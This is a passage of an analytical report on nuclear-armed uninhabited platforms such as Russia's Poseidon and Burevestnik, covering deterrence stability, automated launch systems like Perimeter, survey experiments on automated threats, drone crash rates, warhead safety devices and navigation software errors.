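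Cost matters most to poorer nuclear states that cannot afford a fleet of long-range bombers. A drone might carry a weapon further for less money. But Horowitz and colleagues point out that a cheap drone is less likely to survive, and a weapon that enemy fighters can easily shoot down adds little to second-strike capability. Leaving out the crew does not always save money either, since Russia has had to build new submarines and a special base for Poseidon.

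A government may also distrust its own officers. The crew of a nuclear-armed bomber could refuse an order or, in a coup, turn the weapon against the regime. If the aircraft has no crew and obeys only coded orders from the capital, a dictator needs the loyalty of fewer people. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that this could appeal to a regime that fears its military elite, though no government is publicly known to have chosen a nuclear platform for this reason.

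If only a few people can give the launch order, an enemy can prevent retaliation by killing them. A regime that concentrates control to protect itself from a coup therefore becomes more vulnerable to a foreign attack on its leaders, and may feel pressure to automate the launch decision as well. It still has to trust the engineers who write the software and the technicians who maintain the aircraft.

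### The case that they add stability

Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped found deterrence theory, wrote in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that the nuclear balance is stable only when neither side could strike first and destroy the other's ability to strike back. Uninhabited platforms could help meet this condition.

If a state keeps all its missiles at sites its enemy has mapped, its leaders have only minutes to decide what to do when its radars report an attack. If they wait to find out whether the warning is real, they may have nothing left to fire. This gives them a reason to launch on warning, before any enemy warhead has landed, so a false alarm could start a nuclear war. In a severe crisis they may even decide to strike first. If the same state had a dozen nuclear-armed drones that the enemy could not find, its leaders could wait for proof of an attack and still retaliate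 the next day.

The enemy would benefit too. It would have less reason to worry that a frightened opponent might fire early, and so less reason to fire early itself. It would also have to give up hope of a disarming attack, because even one surviving warhead could destroy a city. A small hidden force might be enough to deter an attack, which could reduce the pressure to build more missiles. A torpedo that takes many hours to arrive is also a poor weapon for a surprise attack on missiles in their silos.

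*Ceci N'Est Pas Une Nuke?* (Nelson 2025) assesses cyber weapons, hypersonic gliders, armed drones and lethal autonomous weapons by whether they favour the defender and whether an opponent can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. It concludes that all four could contribute to stability, particularly if states combine their spread with arms control that limits the weapons' capabilities rather than their numbers. Because its categories are broad, the article is better evidence that drones need not be destabilising than that putting nuclear warheads on them would be safe.

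The stability argument is strongest for a state that has no quiet submarines. Russia, the United States, Britain and France already keep nuclear missiles at sea in crewed submarines, so for them a hidden drone would only be a backup. The argument assumes that a weapon suited to retaliation is unsuited to a first strike, which is true of a slow torpedo but not of every drone. A stealthy drone waiting near an enemy capital could retaliate after an attack, but it could also strike first and kill the enemy's leaders with almost no warning.

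### How much Poseidon adds to Russian deterrence

Poseidon cannot reach most of what Russia would want to hit in a nuclear war. Horowitz and colleagues note that, as a torpedo, it can threaten ports and coastal cities but not inland missile fields, command centres or leadership bunkers. If American defences could stop Russia's missiles, Poseidon would restore only part of the threat. They therefore judge that it would improve Russia's deterrent only marginally, even if it always reached its target.

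They allow an exception for countries whose important targets lie mostly on the coast, or close enough for fallout to reach them. It may matter more for the United States than their argument implies. New York, Los Angeles and several major naval bases are on the coast, and a government can be deterred without expecting to lose every city. Inland targets matter much less to a planner who only wants to deter an attack by threatening heavy losses than to one who wants to destroy the enemy's forces.

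James Mattis, then the US defense secretary, made a simpler objection nine days after Putin's speech. According to the US Department of War's transcript, *Press Gaggle En Route to Oman*, he answered the claim that Russia could strike an American port with a "robotic torpedo" by saying, "They can hit one of our port cities right now today." He added that the United States had never claimed to have a missile defence against Russia, only against North Korea and Iran. He concluded that Russia was spending money on something that did not change the strategic balance.

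Although any defense secretary has good reason to sound unimpressed by an enemy's new weapon, Mattis's answer fit the numbers. A chapter in Boulanin's volume puts Russia's deployed nuclear warheads in 2018 at about 1,420, while the United States had a few dozen long-range interceptors. His answer was weaker on what might happen after an American first strike, or if American defences grew. Russian planners have had more reason to worry about the growth of those defences since January 2025, when President Donald Trump ordered plans for a much larger missile shield aimed at major powers as well as smaller ones.

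Even a militarily redundant weapon could add stability if it made Russian leaders feel safer, but there is little sign that Poseidon has done so. In November 2018, eight months after Putin's speech, Viktor Esin, a former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces, said that Russia would have to adopt a doctrine of pre-emptive strikes if the United States again based intermediate-range missiles in Europe. The promise of Poseidon had not convinced him that Russia could safely wait for an attack, though his remark is only weak evidence because he was retired and Poseidon was years from service.

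Greater confidence might also make Russia bolder. The political scientist Glenn Snyder described a stability-instability paradox, in which two sides that feel safe from all-out nuclear war may take more risks in smaller conflicts. Horowitz and colleagues see this danger mainly at sea. A very powerful warhead would be a bad choice for a limited strike on land because it would invite a massive response, but Russian leaders might be more willing to use Poseidon against a group of warships. Fear of such an attack could make Western navies more cautious. It could also lead Western governments to promise a nuclear response, which would make a nuclear exchange at sea more likely.

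### Insecure states and riskier automation

Horowitz and colleagues propose that the more a state doubts its second-strike capability, the more willing it will be to accept risky forms of automation. A secure state gains little from a nuclear-armed drone and adds a new way for an accident to happen, but an insecure state may decide that the risk of an accident is smaller than the risk of being unable to retaliate. The hypothesis applies to early warning and launch decisions as well as uninhabited platforms.

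The best historical case is Perimeter, a command system the Soviet Union began developing in 1974, meant to guarantee retaliation even if a first strike killed the country's leaders. It entered service in 1985. In the usual account, officials would activate it during a crisis, and sensors would then monitor Soviet territory for the light, radiation, ground shock and air pressure of nuclear explosions. If they detected an explosion and the system could not reach the General Staff, it would wait for a set time, between 15 minutes and an hour, and then pass launch authority to duty officers in a bunker. Those officers could fire rockets that would fly across the country transmitting launch orders to the surviving missiles.

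Accounts differ on how automatic Perimeter was. Some former Soviet officials said that Moscow investigated an automatic system but never deployed it. One chapter in Boulanin's volume uses the name Perimeter for only the signal rockets and Dead Hand for the larger system. Another chapter describes a single system that would query the General Staff, the leader's nuclear briefcase and the missile forces' command centres in turn, and could start retaliation by itself if none responded. According to that chapter, Russia switched Perimeter off in 1995, and the commander of its missile forces confirmed in 2011 that it was working again.

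The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret from the United States, so the system could not have deterred an American attack. Former Soviet officers explained that its purpose was to calm their own leaders, who would no longer have to choose between firing on an uncertain warning and losing the chance to fire at all. The Soviet Union thus took the stability argument seriously enough to build a system around it. The United States could have built much the same system, but it felt more secure and automated less. It had similar signal rockets but never connected them to an automatic trigger because it feared an accident.

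Present-day Russia also fits the hypothesis, but only if insecurity means how leaders feel rather than what an outsider would calculate. Russia has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, yet its leaders complained about American missile defences for years before they confirmed that Poseidon existed. Those complaints matter as evidence because inferring Russia's insecurity from Poseidon alone would be circular.

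North Korea has better grounds for fear, because its arsenal is small, its enemies have excellent surveillance, and South Korea openly plans to strike its leadership in a war. Under a North Korean law of September 2022, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command of the country's nuclear forces. The law could refer to standing orders for officers rather than a computer, but it reflects the same fear that led to Perimeter. It is less clear that this fear explains Haeil, which seems to follow a preset course and which North Korea may value mainly as propaganda.

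The United States has the most secure forces of the three and has been the most reluctant to fly nuclear weapons without a crew. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin called for the United States to consider its own automated response system. Their reasoning also fits the predicted pattern, because they believed faster and stealthier weapons were making the country's existing forces less secure.

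So the hypothesis predicts the direction of all three cases, though American caution also has other explanations, such as a strong tradition of nuclear surety and a large supply of bombers and tankers. The hypothesis is more useful for identifying which states might take the risk than for predicting what they will build, because an insecure state can also protect its weapons by digging deeper shelters, moving missiles on trucks or sending crewed submarines to sea.

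### Ukraine's strike on Russian bombers

In June 2025, a Ukrainian drone attack on air bases across Russia gave nuclear powers a new reason to feel insecure. Ukraine's security services hid short-range attack drones in cargo trucks near the bases, some of which were thousands of kilometres from Ukraine, and launched the drones remotely over Russia's own mobile phone network. *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*, a 2026 Foreign Affairs essay by the former American arms negotiator Rose Gottemoeller, cites Ukraine's count of at least ten strategic bombers destroyed and 41 aircraft damaged in all, including some used for nuclear command and control.

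Russia warned in 2024 that an attack on its strategic forces could bring a nuclear response. The warning did not stop Ukraine from hitting some of the aircraft meant to carry out such a response. Russia retaliated against Kyiv with 400 drones and 40 missiles, all conventional.

The attack strengthens the case for keeping bombers in the air, where a drone hidden in a truck cannot easily reach them. Crews can stay airborne only for limited periods, so the attack also gives air forces a reason to consider uninhabited bombers. But those would have to land eventually, and on the ground they would be as exposed as any other aircraft. Shelters, guards and short-range defences against drones would be cheaper and carry no risk of losing a nuclear weapon in flight. Gottemoeller recommends better defences of this kind, along with stronger deployment sites and more mobile nuclear forces.

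The attack also did not bring Russia close to losing its second-strike capability, which rests mainly on missiles in silos, on trucks and in submarines. Nor can it explain Poseidon or Burevestnik, because Russia had already been working on both for years. The damage to command aircraft may matter more than the loss of the bombers, because Soviet leaders built Perimeter out of fear of losing contact with their forces.

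### Experiments on automated threats

States might also automate nuclear weapons to make their threats more convincing. A threat of nuclear war against another nuclear power is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal. Schelling compared such contests to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver can still swerve. Handing the launch decision to a computer might work the same way, since a computer does not take the consequences into account unless someone has programmed it to.

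In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested this idea in Britain. Participants read a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Putin vaguely warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian troops. They then read an explicit threat to fire at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In one form of the threat, Putin kept control of the decision, and in the other, a computer would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected the NATO action. Participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the threat was in place.

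Each member of the public read only one of the two explicit threats. The members of Parliament (MPs) read both, in random order, because there were too few to divide into groups. Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon and said whether they would support crossing Putin's line. The table compares responses to the automated threat with responses to the one Putin controlled.

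| Participants | Did they find the automated threat more believable? | Did it make them less willing to cross the line? | Did they think an accidental launch more likely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Yes, by about 12 percentage points | Yes; 20% strongly opposed crossing it, against 10.9% | Yes, by over 13 points |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Yes | Slightly, but not statistically significant | Yes |
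| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference (0.6 points) | Yes, by about 9 points | No significant difference (1.6 points) |

The second public experiment was a harder test because it left out a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. People still found the automated threat more believable, but the effect on their willingness to defend Estonia was no longer clear.

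MPs thought Russia about equally likely to fire in both cases, at roughly 39%, yet fewer of them would cross the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less certain of their estimate when a computer was in charge, or may have thought an automated threat would make backing down easier to explain to voters. The experiment did not test either explanation. The nine-percentage-point difference among 117 MPs amounts to about ten people, and average support shifted by only 0.18 points on the full seven-point scale.

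Making the threat explicit mattered more than automating it. In the first experiment, 35% of participants thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon after the vague warning, compared with 56% after an explicit threat, whether or not it was automated. Support for crossing the line fell from 54% to 45%. A government that wants to frighten its opponents can therefore get much of the effect by making an explicit threat without automating it. Explicit threats also had a drawback for Russia: they made the British public more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament.

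Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, call the effects of automation "meaningful but modest" and acknowledge the inconsistencies. They also discuss how a state in a real crisis would struggle to prove that it had automated its launch decision, because it would be very unlikely to publish the software and would have strong reasons to bluff. The scenario removed this problem by having intelligence agencies confirm the system.

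The experiments tested automated launch, not uninhabited platforms, so they are relevant only to platforms that take the decision away from people in a similar way. A drone programmed to attack if it lost contact with its base would take the choice away from its government, much as the computer in the scenario did, and might give that government a similar small advantage. A drone that waits for a human order leaves the decision with people, so the experiments give no reason to think it would make a threat more believable. An enemy that saw a drone on patrol could not tell by looking which kind it was.

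## Loss of control through malfunction

A nuclear-armed drone on patrol would be far more likely to crash than to cause a nuclear explosion. Military drones sometimes lose contact with their pilots or suffer engine failure, and some are lost in deep water. If a crashed drone carried an American warhead, the warhead's safety devices would almost certainly prevent a nuclear explosion. The devices might not stop plutonium from spreading, and they would not help searchers find the weapon.

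### One drone, thirty hours into a patrol

In one hypothetical case, a drone with one nuclear bomb aboard is thirty hours into a patrol over the North Atlantic. A pilot on the ground is controlling it through a satellite when the pilot's screen freezes. An antenna may have broken, a ground computer may have crashed or an enemy may be jamming the signal, and at first the pilot can't tell which. The drone's software detects only that messages have stopped arriving. It waits for a set time in case they resume, then starts its lost-link behaviour.

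Planners choose that behaviour before take-off. Each of the usual settings carries a risk when the cargo is a nuclear weapon.

| Lost-link setting | Reason to choose it | Risk with a nuclear weapon aboard |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | Puts the weapon back under guard | The stored route may be out of date, or the base may be under attack |
| Circle | Gives operators time to restore the link | The drone burns fuel and will soon need another plan |
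| Continue the patrol | Jamming cannot send the whole force home | Nobody can steer it away from a storm, another aircraft or a border |
| Ditch in the sea | Keeps the drone off foreign soil | The state throws away a nuclear weapon, perhaps over a brief radio fault |

Planners can combine lost-link behaviours, for example by having the drone circle for half an hour and then fly home. But a route home that was safe in the second hour of a patrol may lead through a storm or foreign airspace by the thirtieth, so operators have to keep sending updated routes while they still have contact. Lost-link behaviour also depends on the rest of the aircraft working. In September 2009 an American Reaper over northern Afghanistan stopped responding to its operators and kept flying towards the edge of Afghan airspace. The US Air Force sent a crewed fighter to shoot it down.

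A bomber crew whose radio fails has more information to act on than an uninhabited platform would. The crew can try other radios, follow standing orders and listen to ordinary radio traffic. If airline pilots are still talking to controllers as usual, a nuclear war has probably not begun. Engineers could program software to make a similar check, but they would have to think of it in advance.

A drone that has lost its communications link and turned for home might then lose its satellite navigation signal too. It would fall back on inertial sensors, whose errors typically grow by one or two kilometres an hour. After ten hours it might be 20 km from its computed position, far enough to miss a runway or stray across a border. A crew on board could look for a coastline or ask a controller for help. A remote pilot could do much the same through the drone's camera, but not while the link is down.

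Engine failure can also bring down a drone, and many drones, including the Reaper, have only one engine. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Fell Off* describes a Reaper crash that investigators linked to a small retaining ring with a history of wear. The ring was due for replacement after about 1,500 more flight hours. A crew aboard would have made little difference on that flight, because they could not have refitted the propeller in mid-air.

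An onboard crew can influence where a failing aircraft comes down. In March 1961, a B-52 with two nuclear weapons ran out of fuel near Yuba City, California, after a loss of cabin pressure forced it to fly low. The crew bailed out, but the commander stayed until the aircraft was down to about 4,000 feet and steered it away from a populated area. A remote pilot can sometimes do this too, but needs a working link. The pilot of a Reaper whose engine failed over Africa in May 2023 still had one and brought the aircraft down in the ocean, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

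### Finding the weapon

If nobody notices the crash for an hour, the drone could be anywhere within 300 km of its last known position, an area of about 280,000 square kilometres, nearly the size of Italy. An emergency beacon or a radar track might narrow the search, but searchers could not pick up a radio beacon's signal from the seabed.

Finding a lost nuclear weapon can take months, even when witnesses saw it fall. On 17 January 1966 a B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker above the Spanish village of Palomares. Three of its four hydrogen bombs fell on land, and the fourth fell into the Mediterranean. A local fisherman saw the fourth come down under a parachute, but the US Navy still needed about eighty days to find and raise it.

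When a drone crashes at sea, investigators may be unable to determine why. *A $13 Million Military Drone Was Lost in the Mediterranean Sea* (2025) reports that the investigator could not establish a definitive cause for a Reaper's propeller failure because the wreckage was unrecoverable. Another Reaper crashed off Africa in November 2023 and was not recovered either. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident General Atomics MQ-9A Reaper 13-4226, Wednesday 29 November 2023* records that the manufacturer traced the fault to one of two parts in a control unit but could not tell which without the wreckage. If the cause of a nuclear-armed drone's crash could not be found, the air force would have to decide whether to keep flying the others without knowing what had gone wrong.

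The US would search much harder for a nuclear weapon than for a $13 million drone, so these cases probably overstate how often a warhead would stay missing. Crewed aircraft can disappear too. In March 1956 a B-47 bomber vanished over the Mediterranean with two capsules of nuclear weapon material, and searchers never found it or its crew.

### Vehicles that flew on without control

Several uninhabited vehicles have flown a long way after their operators lost control. Horowitz and colleagues warn that encrypted links and automatic return "cannot always guarantee effective control", and cite an American RQ-170 stealth drone that came down in Iran in 2011. They think a malfunction could, at worst, start an accidental escalation. Short of that, a state could lose a nuclear weapon or secret technology, and the malfunction could cause a diplomatic crisis.

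In December 1956 the US Air Force launched a Snark, a pilotless winged missile it was then developing, on a test flight from Florida. The missile strayed off course and did not respond to commands, including the one to self-destruct. The system for ending the flight also relied on equipment aboard the malfunctioning missile. The Snark, which carried no nuclear warhead, was last seen heading towards Brazil, where a farmer found the wreckage in the early 1980s.

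On 10 March 2022, two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a Soviet-made Tu-141 reconnaissance drone flew from Ukrainian airspace over Romania and Hungary and crashed near a student residence in Zagreb, Croatia. The drone weighed about six tonnes, and Croatian officials said it had carried a bomb. Nobody died. Russia and Ukraine both denied launching it, and no NATO aircraft intercepted it.

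The Tu-141 flight showed that a large jet-powered drone can cross three NATO countries during a nearby war without anyone stopping it. NATO did not treat the flight as an attack, but it might have reacted less calmly if the drone had been of a type known to carry nuclear weapons. The Tu-141 is a 1970s design that follows a preset course, so its failure is weak evidence of how well a modern drone with a satellite link would navigate.

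On 5 October 2024, a Russian fighter shot down one of Russia's own S-70 heavy stealth drones over eastern Ukraine, apparently because the drone's operators had lost control of it. The wreckage fell on Ukrainian-held land, and Ukrainian specialists examined it.

A state could safeguard a nuclear-armed drone in the same way, by sending a fighter to follow it. But the fighter's pilot would tire and need replacing, which would give up much of the benefit of a drone that can fly for days. Shooting the drone down would also not recover the weapon. If the S-70 had carried a nuclear bomb, Russia would have had to choose between letting the bomb travel deeper into Ukraine and bringing it down, damaged, near the front line.

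### What a crash does to a warhead

A runaway drone can cross a border and land with its weapon intact, or sink and take the weapon with it. If it hits the ground hard or burns, it can scatter plutonium. A nuclear explosion requires much more than an impact or fire because of how the weapon works.

In a typical weapon, conventional explosives surround a core of plutonium. They must go off at several points at almost exactly the same moment to squeeze the core evenly and start a nuclear explosion. A fire or a hard impact is likely to set them off at only one point, and the lopsided blast breaks the core apart. A weapon is one-point safe if a detonation that starts at one point produces practically no nuclear explosion. The American standard requires that such a detonation have less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds (1.8 kg) of TNT.

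Environmental sensing devices protect against the firing system activating by mistake. These switches stay open until the weapon has been through the conditions of a real attack, such as the acceleration of a missile launch or the fall of a bomb. A warhead in a parked or cruising aircraft has not been exposed to these conditions. Modern American weapons also keep the firing circuit behind a barrier that opens only for a particular coded signal. Some parts needed to detonate the weapon are designed to fail in a fire before the barrier does.

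A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the correct code. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s. They offer little protection in a crash, but if someone hostile recovers the drone intact, the lock keeps them from simply setting off the bomb.

A nuclear weapon's code lock is harder to operate without a crew. A bomber's crew can receive the code by radio and enter it themselves. On a drone, the code has to pass through the data link and the onboard computer, so the lock depends on both. A government that feared losing contact in a war might store the code on the drone, but then a thief who extracted it from the computer could unlock the weapon.

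Two bomber crashes tested one-point safety. At Palomares, the explosives in two of the bombs went off when they hit the ground, scattering plutonium over fields and houses. American troops shipped some 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and plants to the United States. On 21 January 1968, a B-52 caught fire and crashed on the sea ice near Thule, an American air base in Greenland, and the explosives in all four of its bombs went off. In the two crashes combined, the conventional explosives detonated in six of the eight hydrogen bombs, but none produced a nuclear explosion.

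Some later American warheads use a less sensitive explosive that seldom detonates in a fire or a fall, which also makes a repeat of Palomares less likely.

An earlier accident came closer to disaster. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Elise Rowan recounts the accident in a chapter of *Nuclear Scholars Initiative* by Ahn, Davydov and colleagues (2015). One of the bombs had four safety switches. One switch broke in the crash, the aircraft's break-up disabled two more, and the fourth prevented an explosion.

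The break-up at Goldsboro pulled out the rods that a crew would have pulled to drop the bomb, and the bomb went through several steps of its arming sequence as it fell. Rowan explains that engineers who multiply the failure rates of separate parts will underestimate the danger if one event can defeat several parts together. American designers have improved their weapons a great deal since then, but a drone that breaks up in flight could also put its bomb through something very like a deliberate release.

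Russia keeps its warhead safety standards largely secret, and North Korea has published nothing about its warheads that would let outsiders judge how safe they are. The United States carried out many nuclear tests to check one-point safety, whereas North Korea has carried out six nuclear tests in all. The states with the most reason to want a nuclear-armed drone, insecure ones with small arsenals, may therefore also have the least tested warheads.

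### How many crashes to expect

Keeping one drone in the air all year takes 8,760 flight hours. At an illustrative rate of 2 losses per 100,000 hours, the expected number of losses is 0.175 a year, or about one every six years. If the rate stays constant and losses are independent, the chance of at least one loss in ten years is 1 − e^(−1.75), or about 83%.

Published American figures are of the same order. Air Force Times (2024) reported the Air Force's rates of Class A mishaps for the 2023 budget year. Class A is the most serious category, which at the time meant damage of at least $2.5 million, a destroyed aircraft, or a death or permanent total disability.

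| Rate used | Per 100,000 hours | Expected per year, one continuous patrol | Chance of at least one in ten years | Expected per year, twelve continuous patrols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative loss rate | 2 | 0.175 | 83% | 2.1 |
| Class A mishaps, uninhabited aircraft | 2.91 | 0.25 | 92% | 3.1 |
| Class A mishaps, crewed aircraft | 1.18 | 0.10 | 64% | 1.2 |
| Air Force aircraft destroyed | 0.58 | 0.05 | 40% | 0.6 |

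The figure for crewed aircraft covers every type, from trainers to transports. Bombers alone would be a closer comparison, but the Air Force has only about 140, so a single crash can greatly change their annual rate.

There are more Class A mishaps than lost aircraft, since some damaged drones fly again. But most Class A mishaps involving Reapers between 2015 and 2021 destroyed the aircraft. If two thirds of the 2023 drone mishaps also destroyed the aircraft, about 1.9 drones were lost per 100,000 flight hours, which is close to the illustrative figure.

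The last column matters most for the argument that hidden drones would add stability. At 2 losses per 100,000 hours, a government that relied on a dozen such drones would lose about two nuclear-armed aircraft a year.

The American record from the 1960s provides a rough check on the 2023 rate for destroyed aircraft, 0.58. The Air Force kept up to a dozen armed B-52s in the air for much of that decade, and more during the Cuban missile crisis. At the 2023 rate, a dozen continuous patrols would lose about four aircraft in seven years. Between January 1961 and January 1968, five B-52s crashed with nuclear weapons aboard. Fewer bombers were in the air in some years, so the 1960s rate was probably somewhat higher than 0.58.

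A purpose-built nuclear drone should be more reliable than a Reaper, because it would probably have more than one engine, spare flight computers and much stricter maintenance. To bring the ten-year risk for a single patrol below 10%, its loss rate would have to be about 0.12 per 100,000 hours, roughly a seventeenth of the illustrative rate. Airliners achieve that, but they have two pilots aboard and access to a mechanic every few hours, which a drone that stays up for days would lack.

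Accident rates can change within a few years. The Associated Press' *Data shows a spike in military aircraft accidents in 2024* (2025) reported that the American military's rate of severe aircraft accidents was 55% higher in the 2024 budget year than four years earlier. Losses can also be correlated, since a satellite failure or the same part wearing out across the fleet could bring down several drones in a week.

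The risk that a crash will cause a nuclear explosion depends heavily on the warhead's safety devices. Since 1968, American standards have required that a weapon in an accident have less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear explosion before it receives its arming signal. At 0.175 crashes a year, the yearly risk for one patrol is therefore less than one in five million. If a less experienced state's warheads were a thousand times more likely to explode in this way, the yearly risk would be about one in 5,700, which no sensible government should accept for a weapon that might never be needed.

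These are design targets, and too few warheads have been in crashes to confirm that the targets are met. Rowan notes that no nuclear weapon has ever gone off by accident, and that this leaves engineers with very little data for estimating how likely an accidental detonation is.

### When the engine is a reactor

A nuclear-powered vehicle can release radioactive material even if its warhead stays intact or it carries none. On 8 August 2019, an explosion near the Russian missile test site at Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed five employees of Rosatom, the state nuclear company, and reportedly two servicemen. *Intel Sheds Light on Russian Explosion* (Bugos, 2019) quotes Rosatom's explanation that the accident involved "isotopic sources of fuel on a liquid propulsion unit". That wording suggests that the device drew heat or electricity from decaying radioactive material, not from a reactor.

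The United States disagreed. In October 2019 Thomas DiNanno, a State Department official, told a United Nations committee that a nuclear reaction had occurred while the Russians were recovering a Burevestnik missile. According to *US Reveals Assessment of Russian Explosion* (Bugos, 2019), he said the missile had been on the seabed since a failed test in early 2018.

The physical evidence favours the American account. Russia's weather service reported short-lived fission products in the plume but later deleted the statement. These products form when atoms split in a chain reaction and decay within hours or days, so a simple isotope source could not have supplied them. Hecla and Kemp (2026), in *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile*, conclude that the core restarted during the recovery. They also note that Russian stations along the plume's expected path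 went offline. The stations are part of the international network that monitors nuclear tests.

The order of events is less certain. Hecla told NPR that the reactor may have restarted as the team hauled it up, causing the explosion. A source quoted by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists said that a recovery vessel exploded first, setting off the reaction. In either case, people died recovering the missile more than a year after it crashed.

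Hecla and Kemp's study also estimates the radioactivity from a successful flight. The reactor in their model missile produces 4.3 ± 1.3 megawatts at cruising speed. The missile weighs about 3.3 tonnes, of which only around one tonne is available for the reactor core and its shielding. With so little shielding, many neutrons escape and make the surrounding air radioactive.

The missile's reactor creates an estimated 5 terabecquerels or more of radioactive gas per megawatt-hour, and up to about 47 if it has no shielding. A terabecquerel is a trillion atomic decays per second. If the reactor ran at 4.3 megawatts, the 15-hour Burevestnik flight that Russia announced in October 2025 would have produced more than 300 terabecquerels. Nearly all of it would be argon-41, which loses half its radioactivity in under two hours, so only about a ten-thousandth would remain a day later. Over the empty Arctic,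 the gas alone would probably harm few people.

Most of the argon forms outside the missile rather than in the air that passes through the engine, so even a sealed reactor would leave a trail. Hecla and Kemp's estimate leaves out radioactive material that leaks from the hot fuel or wears off the engine, because they could not calculate it without knowing the real design. This material could last much longer than the argon.

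A crash would be worse, because the reactor has no containment building and might break open on impact. Hecla and Kemp's preferred fuel for the model is uranium enriched to 95%, which is weapons-grade, so a missile that crashed in another country might also leave bomb material there. They judge the weapon's military value to be modest and think the peacetime dangers of testing, accidents and recovery may be its most serious problem.

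Weather can also cause a loss of control. Chris Spedding, a technology risk researcher interviewed in Scientific American's *Here’s How a Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile Works*, listed rain, gusts of wind and birds among the hazards of flying a reactor at low altitude. Moist air or debris passing through the core can disturb both the nuclear reaction and the airflow.

A reactor also removes the fuel limit that would bring down an ordinary runaway drone. Hecla and Kemp think Burevestnik could fly for tens to hundreds of hours before radiation and wear destroyed it. At its estimated speed, it could travel more than 9,000 km in ten hours without control. Such a missile has no good preset response to losing contact with its operators, because ditching it would put a hot reactor in the sea and bringing it home would mean landing one.

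### Crews make mistakes too

People caused several of the accidents that make crewed patrols look dangerous. The fire over Greenland began after a crew member put foam cushions near a heating vent. The bomber over Palomares hit its tanker while its crew was trying to refuel. On the ground, in 1980, a technician at Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a tool that pierced a Titan II missile's fuel tank. The missile later exploded and threw its warhead out of the silo.

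Eleven airmen died in the crashes at Palomares, Goldsboro and Thule, seven of them aboard the bombers and four aboard the tanker at Palomares. Flying the bombers without crews would have spared those seven, and the crew's cushions that caught fire and caused the Thule crash would not have been aboard. Horowitz and colleagues point out that automation has made airliners and nuclear power plants safer, and in principle it could do the same for some parts of a nuclear patrol.

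Drones still depend on people on the ground, including mechanics who service the aircraft and workers who load the weapons. Task & Purpose counted 12 Reapers lost in accidents outside combat since 2021, some through mechanical failure and others through mistakes by their pilots on the ground. The people who died at Nyonoksa were recovering an uncrewed missile.

Accident statistics don't establish how much a crew improves safety. Crewed aircraft had fewer than half as many serious mishaps per hour in 2023 as uninhabited ones, but the uninhabited Reaper is relatively cheap, and designers accept risks with it that they would not accept with people aboard. The figures also miss much of what crews do to prevent accidents, since a pilot who notices a wrong reading and lands safely may not appear in them.

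The United States stopped flying nuclear weapons on airborne alert after the Thule crash. A nuclear-armed drone would therefore replace a parked bomber rather than a crewed bomber on constant patrol. A parked bomber has no crew in the air to protect and cannot crash with a nuclear weapon aboard.

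## Software errors, deception and hacking

A software error can send a drone to the wrong place while it still flies normally, whereas a broken propeller brings it down. An enemy may try to cause such an error on purpose. If the warhead can't arm without a coded order from a person, most of these errors would result in a stray or lost weapon. A nuclear strike on the wrong target would require a fault in the software that handles the order, or a fault that appears after leaders have given the order.

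### What the software decides

SIPRI's *The Impact of AI on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, edited by Boulanin, describes the basic design of an autonomous system. Sensors feed a mathematical model of the surroundings, a program uses the model to choose an action, and motors or control surfaces carry it out. An error in the sensors or the model will make the system act wrongly even if the program contains no mistake.

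On a nuclear-armed vehicle, this software would have up to four jobs.

| Job | What goes in | What it decides | How an error could hit the wrong target or a third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Satellite signals, inertial sensors, stored maps | Where the vehicle is and which way to steer | The weapon goes off at what the computer takes for the right place, but is somewhere else |
| Evasion of defences | Radar or sonar warnings, known positions of defences | When to turn, dive or speed up, and how to rejoin the route | A detour leads through a neutral country's airspace or waters, where the vehicle crashes or attacks |
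| Target recognition | Radar, sonar or camera data, a library of known targets | Whether an object is the intended target | A neutral warship or a merchant ship looks enough like the target |
| Mission rules | Orders, codes, the clock, the state of the radio link | Whether to patrol, go home, arm or attack | An old target list sends the weapon to the wrong country, or a misread condition starts an attack |

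Small navigation errors grow over long journeys. If a vehicle's heading is off by one degree and nothing corrects it, the vehicle will be about 175 km off course after 10,000 km. Designers guard against this by comparing several sources of position, but when two sources disagree, the software still has to choose which one to use.

Target recognition is harder. According to SIPRI, traditional methods require engineers to supply examples of each target against every background and in all weather. Machine learning can reduce that work by finding the distinguishing features itself, such as those that separate an airliner from a strategic bomber. But it needs a great deal of data, and recordings of an enemy's warships in a nuclear war are scarce.

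Poseidon may avoid the problem of misidentifying targets, since Horowitz and colleagues found no evidence in 2019 that it selects its own. In *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Hruby and Miller (2021) thought it probably heads for a detonation point set before launch. If so, it could not mistake one ship for another, but a navigation error could still take it to the wrong port.

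Even very simple mission rules can matter a great deal. After the Cold War, Russia and the United States agreed to stop aiming their missiles at each other in peacetime. Horowitz and colleagues cite reports that Russian missiles launched without a flight plan would automatically revert to their wartime targets in the United States. Such a rule saves time if leaders have ordered a strike, but in an accidental launch it would direct the missile at one of those targets even though nobody had ordered an attack.

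### Brittle software and normal accidents

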